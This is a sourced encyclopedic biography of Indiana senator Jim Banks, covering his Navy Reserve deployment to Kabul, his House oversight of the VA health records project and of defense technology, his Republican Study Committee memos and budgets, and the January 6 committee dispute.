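# Jim Banks: career and public record of the US senator from Indiana

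## From Columbia City to the Senate: elections and Navy Reserve service

Jim Banks has been the junior United States senator from Indiana since 3 January 2025. A Republican born in 1979 in Columbia City, in the state's northeast, he spent six years in the Indiana Senate and eight in the US House of Representatives before winning his seat. WBIW's *Senator Jim Banks highlights first two years in U.S. Senate* (2026) reported that he released a recap of the first two years of his six-year term in December 2026. Much of his work in Washington has concerned the armed forces and China, and he now sponsors bills to restrict exports of AI chips to China. He served in Afghanistan as a Navy Reserve officer and has drawn on that experience in most of his campaigns and committee work since.

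### How Congress divides its work

Congress has two chambers. The 435 members of the House face election every two years, and the 100 senators serve six-year terms. A bill must pass both chambers before the president can sign it.

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, each with its own field, such as armed services or banking, and in their subcommittees. Members question officials at hearings and amend bills in sessions called markups. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings and bills go ahead. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, leads its questioning and negotiates for it but does not control the agenda. Banks has been both a chair and a ranking member.

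Banks chaired the Republican Study Committee (RSC), the largest conservative caucus in the House, from 2021 to 2023. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an outlook or an interest. Despite its name, the RSC is not a committee of Congress and cannot pass bills.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual defense policy bill. It authorises military programmes and sets rules for the Pentagon, while separate appropriations bills provide the money. Because the NDAA nearly always passes, members often attach other measures that would stall on their own. Even if one chamber adopts an amendment, the House and Senate can still remove it when they negotiate the final text.

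### Early career and the Indiana Senate

Banks's father worked in a factory and his mother cooked in a nursing home. He was the first in his family to go to college, according to his Senate office's January 2025 biography. His parents "hated politics and politicians", he told Strzalkowski (2017) in *Reservist brings post-9/11 military experience to Congress*. He became involved in politics while at Indiana University, as a College Republican and a congressman's intern, and later earned a business degree from Grace College.

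The most detailed list of Banks's early jobs is in *Senator James E. Banks*, by Combat Veterans For Congress, a political action committee that endorsed him. He worked in the policy department of Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation, from 2002 to 2008. He then moved to business development at a Fort Wayne construction company and, in 2013, to commercial real estate.

Banks began his political career in the county party, chairing the Whitley County Republicans from 2007 to 2011, a period that included his first two campaigns. In 2008 he beat a sitting councilman, Scott Darley, in the primary for an at-large seat on the county council. In 2010 he won the Indiana Senate seat for the 17th district, which included Whitley, Huntington, Wabash and Grant counties.

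As a state senator, Banks backed right-to-work legislation with help from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers. Such laws bar contracts that require workers to pay union fees. Supporters see this as a matter of individual choice, while unions object that workers who pay nothing still benefit from the contract. Indiana enacted its law in 2012.

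Banks also chaired the state senate's committee on veterans and the military. A 2022 biography from the Office of Congressman Jim Banks credits him with leading "many significant pro-growth, pro-family, and pro-veteran reforms" in those years but doesn't specify any of them. The senate's leader, David Long, appointed him chairman while he was in Afghanistan, according to WISH-TV's *State senator returns from deployment in Afghanistan*. Banks did not resume his duties until the 2015 session was over, which left him one regular session, in 2016, to run the committee in person. Combat Veterans For Congress lists awards to him from the Indiana American Legion in 2013 and 2014, and one from the state's Disabled American Veterans.

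### The Navy Reserve and Kabul

Unlike most politicians with a military record, Banks ran for office before he served. He told Strzalkowski that he was about 30 and nearing the age limit, and that his father had always regretted not enlisting. He chose the Navy because it had a direct commission programme, which commissions people with established civilian careers as officers.

Combat Veterans For Congress gives the fullest account of what followed, but it says Banks reported for active duty in September 2015, months after he had come home. The sequence below uses 2014 instead.

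- **March 2012:** Banks took the oath as an ensign, the lowest officer rank, at the Indiana Statehouse and joined a cargo-handling battalion.
- **December 2012 to March 2014:** He trained part-time for the Supply Corps, the branch of Navy officers who handle logistics, purchasing and equipment. The course combined correspondence work with two-week periods at a Navy school in Newport, Rhode Island. He finished it as a lieutenant junior grade.
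- **April 2014:** He received orders to mobilise.
- **September 2014:** He reported for duty and went through combat training at Fort Jackson, South Carolina.
- **7 October 2014:** He left for Afghanistan.
- **7 April 2015:** He transferred to Norfolk, Virginia, and left active duty.

Other records support several of these steps. Indiana Public Media's *State Senator Taking Leave, Being Deployed To Afghanistan* mentions that Banks missed the last week of the 2014 legislative session for training in Rhode Island. A military video record, DVIDS's *Lt. j. g. James Banks* (2014), places him in Kabul on 10 December 2014 at the expected rank. Banks and several news outlets say he spent eight months in Afghanistan, but by the dates above he was there for about six months, within about seven months of active duty.

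In Kabul he worked on foreign military sales for the Combined Security Transition Command, the coalition body that built up and equipped the Afghan forces. Foreign military sales is the US government programme that supplies American military equipment to partner forces. Many countries pay for this equipment, but the United States largely paid for Afghanistan's. As vehicle commodity manager, Banks was responsible for supply and maintenance questions for the Afghan army's wheeled vehicles. He also dealt with Afghan officers and handled classified documents for release to them and to coalition members.

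Banks's job in Afghanistan was mainly desk work, but it was not entirely safe. Combat Veterans For Congress credits him with a Defense Meritorious Service Medal and more than 40 "high risk" convoy missions around Kabul, serving as driver, vehicle commander or guard. This report relies on the group alone for both claims.

Banks was up for re-election that November and would be absent for the whole 2015 session. He told Indiana Public Media that he had been ready to resign until senate staff pointed him to a state law allowing officeholders on active duty to take temporary leave. Pete Buttigieg, then mayor of South Bend and also a Navy reservist, had used it shortly before. Banks won re-election unopposed and took his oath from Afghanistan over Skype. Local Republican precinct officials then held a caucus to choose his replacement and picked his wife, Amanda Banks, whom he had encouraged to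 run. WFYI's *Banks To Be Sworn In As Husband's Replacement* (2014) reported that the state's chief justice would swear her in that December.

Banks needed only paperwork to regain his state Senate seat. *Banks rejoins state Senate after military deployment* (Kelly, 2016) reports that he sent Long a letter of reinstatement, Long notified Amanda Banks and the state party chair, and Banks resumed his duties the same day, 8 May 2015.

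Sources differ on whether Banks came home on 14 or 21 April 2015, both Tuesdays. WISH-TV reported that he arrived on a Tuesday and that Amanda Banks would work at the Statehouse for another week. The 21st fits better because the session ran until 29 April, and Kelly also puts his return at the end of the month.

It is unclear whether Banks still serves in the Navy Reserve. In 2022 his House office wrote that he "currently serves in the U.S. Navy Reserve". His Senate website now calls him a "U.S. Navy veteran" and does not mention current service, while some other biographies still list him as a reservist. A veteran can also be a current reservist, so the safest conclusion is that he remained in the Reserve until at least 2022.

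### The 2016 House race

Banks declared his run for Congress on 12 May 2015, four days after returning to the state senate from his deployment. He "walked off the plane and immediately became a candidate", as he put it in Jewish Insider's *Jim Banks* (2017). He sought the seat for Indiana's 3rd district, which Marlin Stutzman was giving up to run for the US Senate.

The Republican primary was the main contest in a district where about 70 percent of voters later supported Donald Trump. Banks faced five opponents and had the endorsement of the Club for Growth, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending. His closest rival, the businessman Kip Tom, raised $950,000 before the primary to Banks's $850,000, but Tom's total included a $150,000 loan from himself. Together, the candidates spent more than $2 million.

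Banks won the primary with 34 percent of the vote, which was enough because Indiana holds no runoff. He won the general election comfortably and never again had a race for the seat as close as that primary. He took 64.7 percent in 2018 and 67.8 percent in 2020, then won a fourth term in 2022.

In Washington he presented himself as the most recently deployed member of Congress and joined the House Armed Services Committee. He told Jewish Insider that the US posture he had seen in Kabul "made little sense" to him.

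### The $85 billion claim

Banks had helped to manage some of the Afghan government's equipment, so he could speak about it with more authority than most of his colleagues when that government collapsed in August 2021. At a press conference that month, he said that the Taliban now had access to "over $85 billion worth of American military equipment", according to KTRH's *Taliban Has Access To "Over $85 Billion" In US Military Equipment* (2021). On 30 August he went further, saying that "all of" the $85 billion in equipment had fallen into enemy hands. Trump and several other Republicans used similar figures.

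The $85 billion figure overstated the value of the equipment. Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it "statistically rubbish". FactCheck.org's *Republicans Inflate Cost of Taliban-Seized U.S. Military Equipment* (2021) traced it to the Afghanistan Security Forces Fund, for which Congress had approved $82.9 billion since 2001. About half of that went to "sustainment", chiefly the salaries of Afghan soldiers and police, and another share went to training and buildings. Equipment and transport came to a little over $18 billion, roughly a quarter. A separate fact check carried by WIZM (2021) arrived at about $24 billion by applying one percentage to the whole two decades. Both estimates are far below $85 billion, and years of fighting had used up much of what that money bought.

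In March 2022, the Pentagon gave Congress a firmer estimate in a report that lawmakers had required. CNN's *US left behind $7 billion of military equipment in Afghanistan* (2022) reported its main findings, that the United States had supplied $18.6 billion of equipment since 2005 and that $7.12 billion of it remained in the country after the withdrawal. The *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the government's watchdog for the reconstruction effort, gave nearly the same figure for the equipment left behind. Banks's individual counts were closer to the later figures than his dollar total was.

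| | Banks, August 2021 | Later official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | over $85 billion | $7.12 billion left behind (CNN) |
| Vehicles | 75,000 | over 40,000 left behind (CNN) |
| Small arms | over 600,000 | over 300,000 weapons left behind (CNN) |
| Aircraft | over 200 | 162 held by the Afghan air force on 31 July 2021, of which 131 were usable (SIGAR) |

So the counts of vehicles and weapons were up to about double the actual numbers, and the dollar figure was about twelve times too high. The aircraft count was further off than it appears from the table, because Afghan crews flew dozens of aircraft to Uzbekistan and US troops disabled 78 at Kabul airport. The disabled aircraft are also evidence against another of Banks's statements, that there had never been a plan to destroy or evacuate any of the equipment. FactCheck.org found evidence of both, though it said people could fairly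 debate whether there had been enough planning.

The Pentagon's $7 billion estimate is uncertain because officials did not know what condition the remaining vehicles were in, and SIGAR could not inspect any of the equipment after the Taliban takeover. But no plausible correction would bring it close to $85 billion. Banks's underlying complaint is better supported, since SIGAR concluded that the abandoned equipment, weapons and facilities "have formed the core of the Taliban security apparatus".

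Banks came closest to replying when he defended a related claim, that the Taliban now had more Black Hawk helicopters than 85 percent of the world's countries. He told Specht (2021), in *Congressman half right about Black Hawks left in Afghanistan*, that only 29 countries had any, so a single helicopter would make the statement true. His office conceded that nobody knew how many the Taliban held, and his spokesman blamed the Pentagon for not giving a number. Neither man addressed the $85 billion in that exchange.

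### The 2024 Senate race

In November 2022 Banks narrowly lost an internal contest for majority whip, the third-ranking Republican post in the House. On 17 January 2023 he announced that he would run for the Senate seat that Mike Braun was leaving to run for governor. A December 2022 poll by Bellwether Research had put Banks at 10 percent, behind the former governor Mitch Daniels at 32. Daniels did not run, and Trump endorsed Banks.

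Banks had been more critical of Trump before that endorsement. Two weeks before the 2016 election, he called Trump "extremely flawed". In 2017 he still spoke to Jewish Insider of Trump's "flawed and crude comments", though by then he also praised the president's agenda.

One Republican, the egg farmer and former Rose Acre Farms chairman John Rust, tried to oppose him, but state law limits who can enter a party's primary. Candidates must have voted in that party's primary the last two times they voted in any primary, or get permission from the county party chair. Rust called himself a lifelong Republican but had sometimes voted in Democratic primaries. He said he did so to support people he knew, according to LPM's *Egg farmer John Rust sues to get on Indiana U.S. Senate primary* (2023). He last voted in a Republican primary in 2016, and his county chair refused permission.

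Rust sued state election officials in September 2023. Banks was not a party to the case. A trial judge ruled for Rust, finding that the law, which legislators had amended in 2021, unduly burdened the right to associate with a party and to vote effectively. The Indiana Supreme Court announced in February 2024 that it would rule for the state. On 27 February the Indiana Election Commission, two Republicans and two Democrats, voted unanimously to take Rust off the ballot, as State Affairs (2024) reported.

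The court gave its full reasoning on 6 March in Massa's opinion in *Morales v. Rust* (2024), which upheld the law by three votes to two. Chief Justice Loretta Rush joined the dissent. Rust then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and it declined on 7 October 2024, according to the League of Women Voters' *Morales v. Rust*. Banks had won the primary long before then, with all 475,729 votes.

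By the end of June Banks had raised $5.55 million, while his Democratic opponent in the general election, the psychologist Valerie McCray, had raised about $61,500. He skipped the Indiana Debate Commission's only debate, on 29 October, leaving McCray and the Libertarian Andrew Horning to debate each other. On 5 November he won 58.64 percent of the vote to McCray's 38.77 and carried every county except Lake, Marion and Monroe.

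## Defense and technology oversight in the House

Banks entered the House in January 2017. Over four terms he led or helped lead several smaller panels on the armed forces, veterans and technology, though he never chaired a full committee.

### The veterans' health records project

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million veterans. For over 30 years it has kept their records in a system called VistA, which is expensive to maintain and exchanges records poorly with the military and with private doctors. VA had tried to modernise it three times since 2001 and had given up each time.

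In June 2017 VA decided to buy Cerner's commercial health record system, which the military was already installing. A single record could then follow each service member from active duty into civilian life. VA signed the contract in May 2018, with a ceiling of $10 billion. Including new computers, building work and management, it expected to spend about $15.8 billion over ten years.

On 12 July 2018 the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs created a Subcommittee on Technology Modernization, mainly to oversee this project. It had three Republicans and two Democrats, with Banks as chairman, according to the committee's *Chairman Roe, Ranking Member Walz Name Lawmakers to New Subcommittee* (2018). Banks could put witnesses under oath and request documents, but he could not change the contract. He argued that Congress usually took an interest in a government project only after it had become a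 scandal, and that it should watch this one from the start.

His first hearing, on 13 September 2018, was about who was in charge of the project. Congress had created an Interagency Program Office in 2008 to be the "single point of accountability" for shared health records. Its director, Lauren Thompson, conceded that it did not play that role for the new system (transcript in House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *The Role of the Interagency Program Office in VA Electronic Health Record*, 2019). The office could make recommendations but could not settle disputes between the two departments. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said neither department had been willing to give up control. When Banks showed a diagram of the boards overseeing the project, she counted at least 16 boxes on it.

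Banks also pressed John Windom, the VA official running the project, about his staff. Windom's predecessor had resigned in August after about a month in charge, and the chief medical officer had left too. Banks asked whether anyone in the office had ever managed such a project to completion in a large health system. Windom pointed to contractors from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and described the government's own expertise as "limited". The two departments replaced the Interagency Program Office with a new joint office in late 2019.

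By the second hearing, on 14 November 2018, VA's cost estimate had risen to about $16.1 billion. Banks asked why it had risen by some $350 million before the real work began, when the project was spending less than planned. Windom answered that the first estimate had left out the salaries of government employees. Banks doubted this because he reckoned $350 million would pay for about 2,000 full-time employees, and the office had fewer than 300, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *180-Day Review of the Electronic Health Record Modernization Program* (2019).

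That comparison was mistaken, because the $350 million covered ten years. It comes to $35 million a year, or about $130,000 for each of the 269 employees VA planned to have, a believable figure. Banks had a stronger point about contractors and other support, which he calculated would cost $583 million more over the life of the project. Windom attributed the increase to clinical councils, workflow planning and a satellite office in the Pacific Northwest, but did not break it down. Banks called the explanations "fuzzy" and told him to expect a request for the financial records.

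Banks also raised reports that nearly all the computers at the first sites, in Spokane and Seattle, were incompatible with the new system. A VA technology official confirmed that most were five years old and needed replacing. Banks questioned the choice of sites too. The committee had wanted an early installation in North Chicago, where VA and the military run a hospital together. Windom replied that it was cheaper to start in the Northwest, where Cerner was already working for the military, and that North Chicago would follow the military's schedule.

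Banks lost the chairmanship in January 2019 because Democrats had won the House, and he became the subcommittee's ranking member. He had said at the November hearing that one test of good oversight was whether anyone could tell the difference when party control changed.

VA started using the system in Spokane in October 2020, seven months later than Windom had projected, and added four more sites in 2022. Clinicians there reported problems with patient safety and reliability. Harris (2026) told Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that VA halted further installations in April 2023 to repair the existing ones. The only exception was North Chicago, which received the system in March 2024.

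Installations resumed in 2026, when VA added 13 sites in six months. The three in Indiana, including Fort Wayne in Banks's old House district, went live that August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). VA officials told GAO that the first four sites of the year, all in Michigan, were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users was unfinished. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (GAO, November 2026) also found that VA had not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations and still lacked a complete master schedule. VA plans 26 more installations in 2027 and aims to finish about 170 sites by 2031.

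The cost has since grown by much more than the increase Banks questioned. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022, and in 2026 VA raised the contract's ceiling from $10 billion to $27 billion. VA says it told members of Congress in September 2025 that the whole rollout would cost $37.2 billion, but Democratic committee staff say it never explained that figure or disclosed that Oracle would receive nearly $27 billion of it (Will, 2026, *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify*). Oracle's chief executive, Michael Sicilia, testified under subpoena that the company's leaders had not influenced the negotiations (Oliverio, 2026, *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*).

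By then VA had a still higher estimate of $56.5 billion, and auditors were waiting for the records behind it (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*). The main estimates cover different periods and items, so comparing them does not give an exact overrun.

| Date of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | $15.8 billion | VA's ten-year plan, without government salaries |
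| November 2018 | $16.1 billion | VA's ten-year plan, with government salaries |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | $32.7 billion for 13 years of installation and $17.1 billion for 15 years of upkeep (Institute for Defense Analyses) |
| September 2025 | $37.2 billion | VA's figure for the rollout through 2031 |
| November 2026 | $56.5 billion | VA's figure, with supporting records outstanding |

In the 2022 estimate, installation alone costs about double the 2018 total. Banks was right to ask early on for the basis of VA's numbers, which Congress was still requesting eight years later.

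### The Future of Defense Task Force

The House Armed Services Committee made Banks co-chair of its Future of Defense Task Force with Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat. The task force had four members from each party. Its job was to judge whether the Pentagon was spending money on the right things and to suggest a course for the next 30 to 50 years. It could not write its conclusions into law, and the members described their final report as a white paper. Press counts of its proposals vary, but the committee's *Future of Defense Task Force Report 2020* (2020) contains 14 numbered recommendations, divided into 61 lettered proposals.

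The task force saw China as the greatest economic and military threat to the United States over the next 20 to 30 years. It considered Russia the more immediate danger, because of its nuclear weapons and its efforts to undermine Western governments, but expected Russian power to fade. American research spending and a free-market economy had given the United States a large lead after the Cold War. The members believed this lead had narrowed sharply and the Pentagon was still buying slightly better versions of old weapons when it should be investing in AI, biotechnology, cyber operations and space.

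Some of their forecasts were too confident. They wrote that China would "soon" overtake the United States as the world's largest economy, perhaps by 2030, but at market exchange rates the American economy is still well ahead.

AI came first among the recommendations. The members thought that the country that won the AI race would gain a military and economic advantage that others might never overcome. They urged the United States to win it "using the Manhattan Project as a model", a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. That programme concentrated scientists and money in one secret government effort. The measures the task force listed under this heading were far more modest:

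- Every major weapons programme should consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving funding.
- New major programmes should be ready to use AI and to connect with the military's shared command networks.
- The Pentagon should have more authority to test mature technologies that might meet its needs.

These changes to how the Pentagon buys things would have made officials consider AI more often, but they did not include a central laboratory, a director or a budget for AI.

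The task force's larger spending recommendations called for the government to spend at least 1 percent of gross domestic product on basic research and development, and for each military service to spend at least 1 percent of its budget on integrating new technologies. It proposed a tenfold increase in funding for offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy from commercial technology companies. It also favoured special visas and scholarships to attract foreign scientists and engineers and keep them in the country.

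The second recommendation was a global treaty on civilian and military uses of AI. The task force compared it to the Geneva Conventions, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Democracies would lead the drafting, but the task force wanted every country to sign, especially those developing AI. The treaty would set an international code of ethics, protect privacy, limit harmful uses and allow for amendments as the technology changed.

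These two recommendations are difficult to pursue at once. The treaty would need China's agreement, and China would have reason to distrust rules written by a rival that was openly trying to win the race. The task force answered that democracies had to lead in the technology to set the terms for its use. It did not explain how they would persuade other countries to accept those terms, or how anyone would check compliance.

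The members' main ethical concerns were surveillance and weapons. They warned that governments could use facial recognition and other monitoring to repress their own people, and noted that more than a third of countries already used some form of AI surveillance. They were more divided about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons might spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately, but could also kill indiscriminately on a new scale.

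The task force did not call for a ban, although about 25 countries had. It urged lawmakers to weigh the moral and legal questions and pointed out that the Pentagon's rule was vague, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without specifying what was appropriate. The AI chapter does not discuss whether an advanced system might pursue goals its developers never intended, which has since become a central question in AI safety.

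The task force called for retiring old weapons, warning that 70 percent of the military's systems would be older models by about 2030 if the Pentagon stayed on its current course. But it did not name any aircraft, ship or vehicle to give up. It asked Congress to commission studies from GAO and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on which systems would remain useful over the next 50 years. A panel drawn from Congress, the Pentagon and the defense industry would then recommend what to retire.

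This would have given a large say to the people with the most to lose from retirements, since factories and bases bring jobs to members' districts and income to contractors. The co-chairs complained in their prologue about the "political and military-industrial loyalties of the past", but their proposal did little to get around the problem.

Several of the task force's ideas later became policy, though others were also promoting them and the report's influence is hard to determine. The United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2021. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised American semiconductor factories, in line with the call to bring manufacturing home. Congress also gave the Defense Innovation Unit nearly $1 billion for 2024, several times what the Pentagon had requested.

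Other proposals failed. New START expired in February 2026 without the successor that the task force wanted. No global AI treaty followed, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in 2024, excludes national defense. The task force considered the 2001 law authorising military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks to be out of date, but Congress has not replaced it. The task force also wanted to expand the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, but the center closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse. Many Republicans had accused it of encouraging censorship.

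### Later posts on defense and China

In 2021 Banks became ranking member of the Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, innovative technologies and information systems. The subcommittee oversaw much of what the task force had studied, including military AI, software and cyber operations. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired it, and Banks needed Democratic votes to change its part of the NDAA.

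In 2023 and 2024, after Republicans won back the House, Banks chaired the Military Personnel subcommittee, which handles pay, health care and recruitment. In March 2023 he held a hearing on the Pentagon's diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which he saw as a distraction from military readiness. Gilbert Cisneros, the Pentagon's head of personnel, defended them as a way to recruit and keep talented people from across the country. The NDAA for 2024 froze hiring for diversity posts and capped the pay of people who held them.

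The subcommittee's work on pay drew wider support. The NDAA for 2025 gave junior enlisted troops a 14.5 percent raise. The raise grew out of proposals by a separate bipartisan panel led by Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican. The House had originally approved 19.5 percent. The Biden administration objected to the cost and wanted to finish its own review of military pay first.

Banks also joined the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. The committee could investigate and issue subpoenas but had to leave legislation to other committees. In December 2023 it published nearly 150 recommendations for reducing American economic and technological dependence on China. Its leaders also sponsored the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Supporters feared that Beijing could use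 the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw, while civil liberties groups called the law an attack on free speech. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

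## Leading House conservatives: the Republican Study Committee and the January 6 dispute

Banks became chairman of the RSC in January 2021, succeeding Mike Johnson of Louisiana, who later became Speaker. Republicans were in the House minority throughout his two-year term, so he could propose and object but rarely pass anything.

### How the caucus uses its influence

The RSC owes its influence mostly to its size. Nearly 75 percent of House Republicans belonged to it in 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House GOP Budget Framework Sets 70 as Full Social Security Claiming Age* (2022). A group that large seldom votes as a bloc, but party leaders have reason to read what it publishes. Its staff write memos on how to argue an issue, and its leaders package members' bills and press the party to adopt them. Former staff also take its ideas into government. Russ Vought, once its executive director,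 ran the White House budget office in Trump's first term.

The caucus's best-known product is an annual model budget. Banks and Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, who led the task force that wrote it, urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a vote on the 2023 version, but she never did. The Hill's *House conservatives propose balancing budget in 7 years with $16.6T in cuts* pointed out that long-term plans like this often have little effect on later law. But they commit the group to specific ideas, which opponents can use in campaigns.

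The first budget under Banks, for fiscal year 2022, proposed $14 trillion in spending cuts over ten years and a balanced budget in five. The second went further on cuts but needed seven years to reach balance. In *RSC Releases FY2023 Budget* (2022), the group put the cuts at $16.6 trillion and the reduction in taxes at $3.9 trillion, with 5 percent more for the military. Its main proposals were:

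- **Retirement:** The age for a full Social Security pension would rise gradually from 67 to 70.
- **Taxes:** Congress would make the 2017 law's individual tax cuts permanent, abolish the estate tax and let businesses deduct more of their investments immediately.
- **Regulation:** Any federal rule with an annual economic impact of $100 million or more would need approval from Congress.
- **Social policy:** The plan included more than 30 anti-abortion measures and eight bills against "critical race theory" in schools, federal agencies and the military.

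The pension proposal drew the most criticism. Senate Democrats said that raising the full retirement age to 70 would cut benefits for future retirees by 21 percent. That figure is about right for someone who retires at the same age as before, because each added year lowers the monthly payment by roughly 7 percent. Supporters answered that benefits would also fall if Congress did nothing. The Daily Signal's *Republican Study Committee Budget Would Reclaim America's Fiscal Future*, on the 2022 plan, warned of a 25 percent reduction for everyone once the trust fund ran out. Congress could also cover the shortfall by raising taxes, but the RSC had ruled that out.

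Banks introduced the Countering Communist China Act in July 2021. It combined RSC members' proposals on sanctions, Chinese investment and Chinese influence in the United States. He offered it as a conservative alternative to a Senate bill that spent heavily on research and chip factories. Democrats, who controlled the House agenda, never brought his bill to a vote.

The Republican Study Committee's *Blueprint to Save America* added a tax break for companies that sold a factory abroad and moved its production home. Its trade chapter was otherwise fairly traditional. It urged allies to promote free trade, called for restrictions to be "carefully targeted" at abuses, particularly by China, and proposed closing the Export-Import Bank, which subsidises some American exports.

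### The working-class memos

On 30 March 2021, Banks sent House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy a six-page memo urging the party to permanently become the party of the working class, although the Republican Study Committee, which Banks led, had long been rooted in small government and low taxes, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Top Republicans Work to Rebrand GOP as Party of Working Class* (2021).

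Banks (2021) argued in *Cementing GOP as the Working-Class Party* that Trump had brought working-class voters into the party and that Republicans would lose them if they returned to their old agenda. Much of his evidence came from campaign donations. Among 2020 presidential campaign donors, 79 percent of mechanics gave to Trump and 94 percent of college professors gave to Biden. Most people never donate, so these figures are weak evidence of how mechanics as a whole voted. Better evidence for his premise is Central Florida Public Media's report that the Republican coalition had grown most since 2010 among white voters without a college degree.

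He recommended five themes:

- tighter limits on both illegal and legal immigration;
- a harder line on trade with China;
- opposition to "wokeness";
- support for small businesses against Wall Street;
- tougher rules for large technology companies.

He also asked McCarthy to set up a Working Families Task Force and have members meet with electricians, nurses and factory workers. His most confrontational request was for party leaders to condemn the "miniscule minority" of House Republicans who disliked the new coalition. Fox News considered this request the biggest change from what McCarthy was already doing.

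The Indiana Democratic Party's *Memo to Rep. Jim Banks* replied that Republicans had voted against the interests of the workers they were courting, and pointed to the Democrats' own support for pandemic relief, a higher minimum wage and cheaper health care. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, called the agenda a repackaged culture war. Banks defended the agenda the following week in The American Mind's *A GOP That Works* (2021) and attributed some of the attention to the number of politicians he had angered.

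Banks returned to the theme in December 2024, as senator-elect, in *Working Families First*, which set out eight priorities for his work in the Senate. The first memo had mainly been advice on winning elections. Banks now promised to support only tax, trade and investment policies that put working families at their centre. He wanted more apprenticeships and technical training, wider use of Pell grants (federal aid for low-income students) to prepare people for work, and a detailed plan to attract investment in manufacturing. He also endorsed Trump's tariffs, a clear departure from the RSC's language on free trade.

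One of his main claims in that memo was that American manufacturing had lost about 3 million jobs and its output had "plummeted" since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The job figure is accurate, but factories produced somewhat more in 2024 than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Automation and higher productivity therefore explain part of the job loss, and tariffs would not reverse that part.

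### Unions and the 2017 tax law

Banks's father was a union factory worker, as Banks recalled in *Renewing the American Dream* (2025), but Banks has usually opposed unions on legislation. He had backed right-to-work legislation in Indiana. In March 2021, three weeks before his memo to McCarthy, the House passed the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which would have made it easier to form unions and weakened state right-to-work laws. Banks opposed it, saying it would force workers to pay dues whether or not they joined a union and would treat many independent contractors as employees. The bill would have let contracts require non-members to pay towards the cost of bargaining, but not to become members. It did not pass the Senate.

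In the 2021 memo, Banks quoted Senator Marco Rubio's support for Amazon workers trying to unionise. Rubio's reason was that Amazon's leaders had chosen to "wage culture war against working-class values", which is an argument against one company, not for unions in general. The 2024 memo does not mention unions. The RSC's 2023 budget opposed project labor agreements on federal construction, under which contractors accept terms negotiated with unions before work begins.

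Banks voted for the 2017 tax law and called its passage "a good day for the future of the American dream". The law permanently cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, while most of the cuts for individuals were due to expire after 2025. In the budget Banks signed, the RSC argued that taxes on business investment reduce wages and that the law had produced record-low unemployment. Unemployment reached a 50-year low in 2019, but it had been falling since 2010.

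Some of the RSC's other tax proposals are hard to reconcile with a working-class agenda. In 2022 the estate tax exempted roughly the first $12 million of an individual's estate, so abolishing it would have directly helped very few working families. The budget also proposed ending capital gains tax for single people with taxable incomes below $75,000, but this would have helped only those who owned taxable investments.

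Banks reconciles these positions by calling Republicans "pro-business and pro-worker, not pro-corporation". He believes workers do best when employers can grow without much interference from government or unions. The critics are right that he has been more willing to confront companies over politics, technology and China than over pay or bargaining power. But immigration and trade also affect people's jobs, so his agenda is more than a culture war.

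### The January 6 dispute

After the 2020 election, Banks urged the Supreme Court to hear a Texas lawsuit challenging the results in four states Biden had won, as The Daily Beast's *Election-Denying Republican Jim Banks Launches Senate Bid* noted. The court declined to hear it. On 6 January 2021, a mob of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from counting the electoral votes. When the count resumed, Banks voted against certifying Biden's victory.

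Banks later wrote that he had objected to "unconstitutional election rule changes", referring to changes in voting procedures during the pandemic. His complaint was narrower than Trump's claims of widespread fraud, but sustaining the objections would still have thrown out the votes of whole states. The drugmaker Eli Lilly and several other companies stopped donating to him through their political action committees. Banks put the loss at $241,000 and said individual donors had replaced all of it by the end of March.

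Senate Republicans blocked an independent commission on the attack, and in June the House created a select committee instead. Pelosi would appoint its 13 members, five of them after consulting Kevin McCarthy. On 19 July McCarthy proposed Banks as ranking member and Jim Jordan, Rodney Davis, Kelly Armstrong and Troy Nehls as members. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) quoted Banks's response that Pelosi had created the committee "solely to malign conservatives".

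Two days later Pelosi refused to seat Banks and Jordan. Axios' *Pelosi says she did not reject Jordan and Banks over Electoral College objections* (2021) reported her saying that their statements and actions made it "ridiculous" to put them on a committee seeking the truth. She cited as an example Banks's plan to investigate how the Biden administration and Capitol leaders had responded to the attack. She said their votes on the election were not the reason, and she had accepted Nehls, who had also objected.

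McCarthy then withdrew all five names. Axios' *McCarthy pulls Republicans from Jan. 6 select committee after Pelosi rejects picks* (2021) reports that he called the refusal unprecedented and an "egregious abuse of power". On 26 July the House voted 218–197 to set aside a Republican resolution urging Pelosi to seat them, according to Legilist (2021). The committee went ahead with two Republicans whom Pelosi chose, Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, both critics of Trump.

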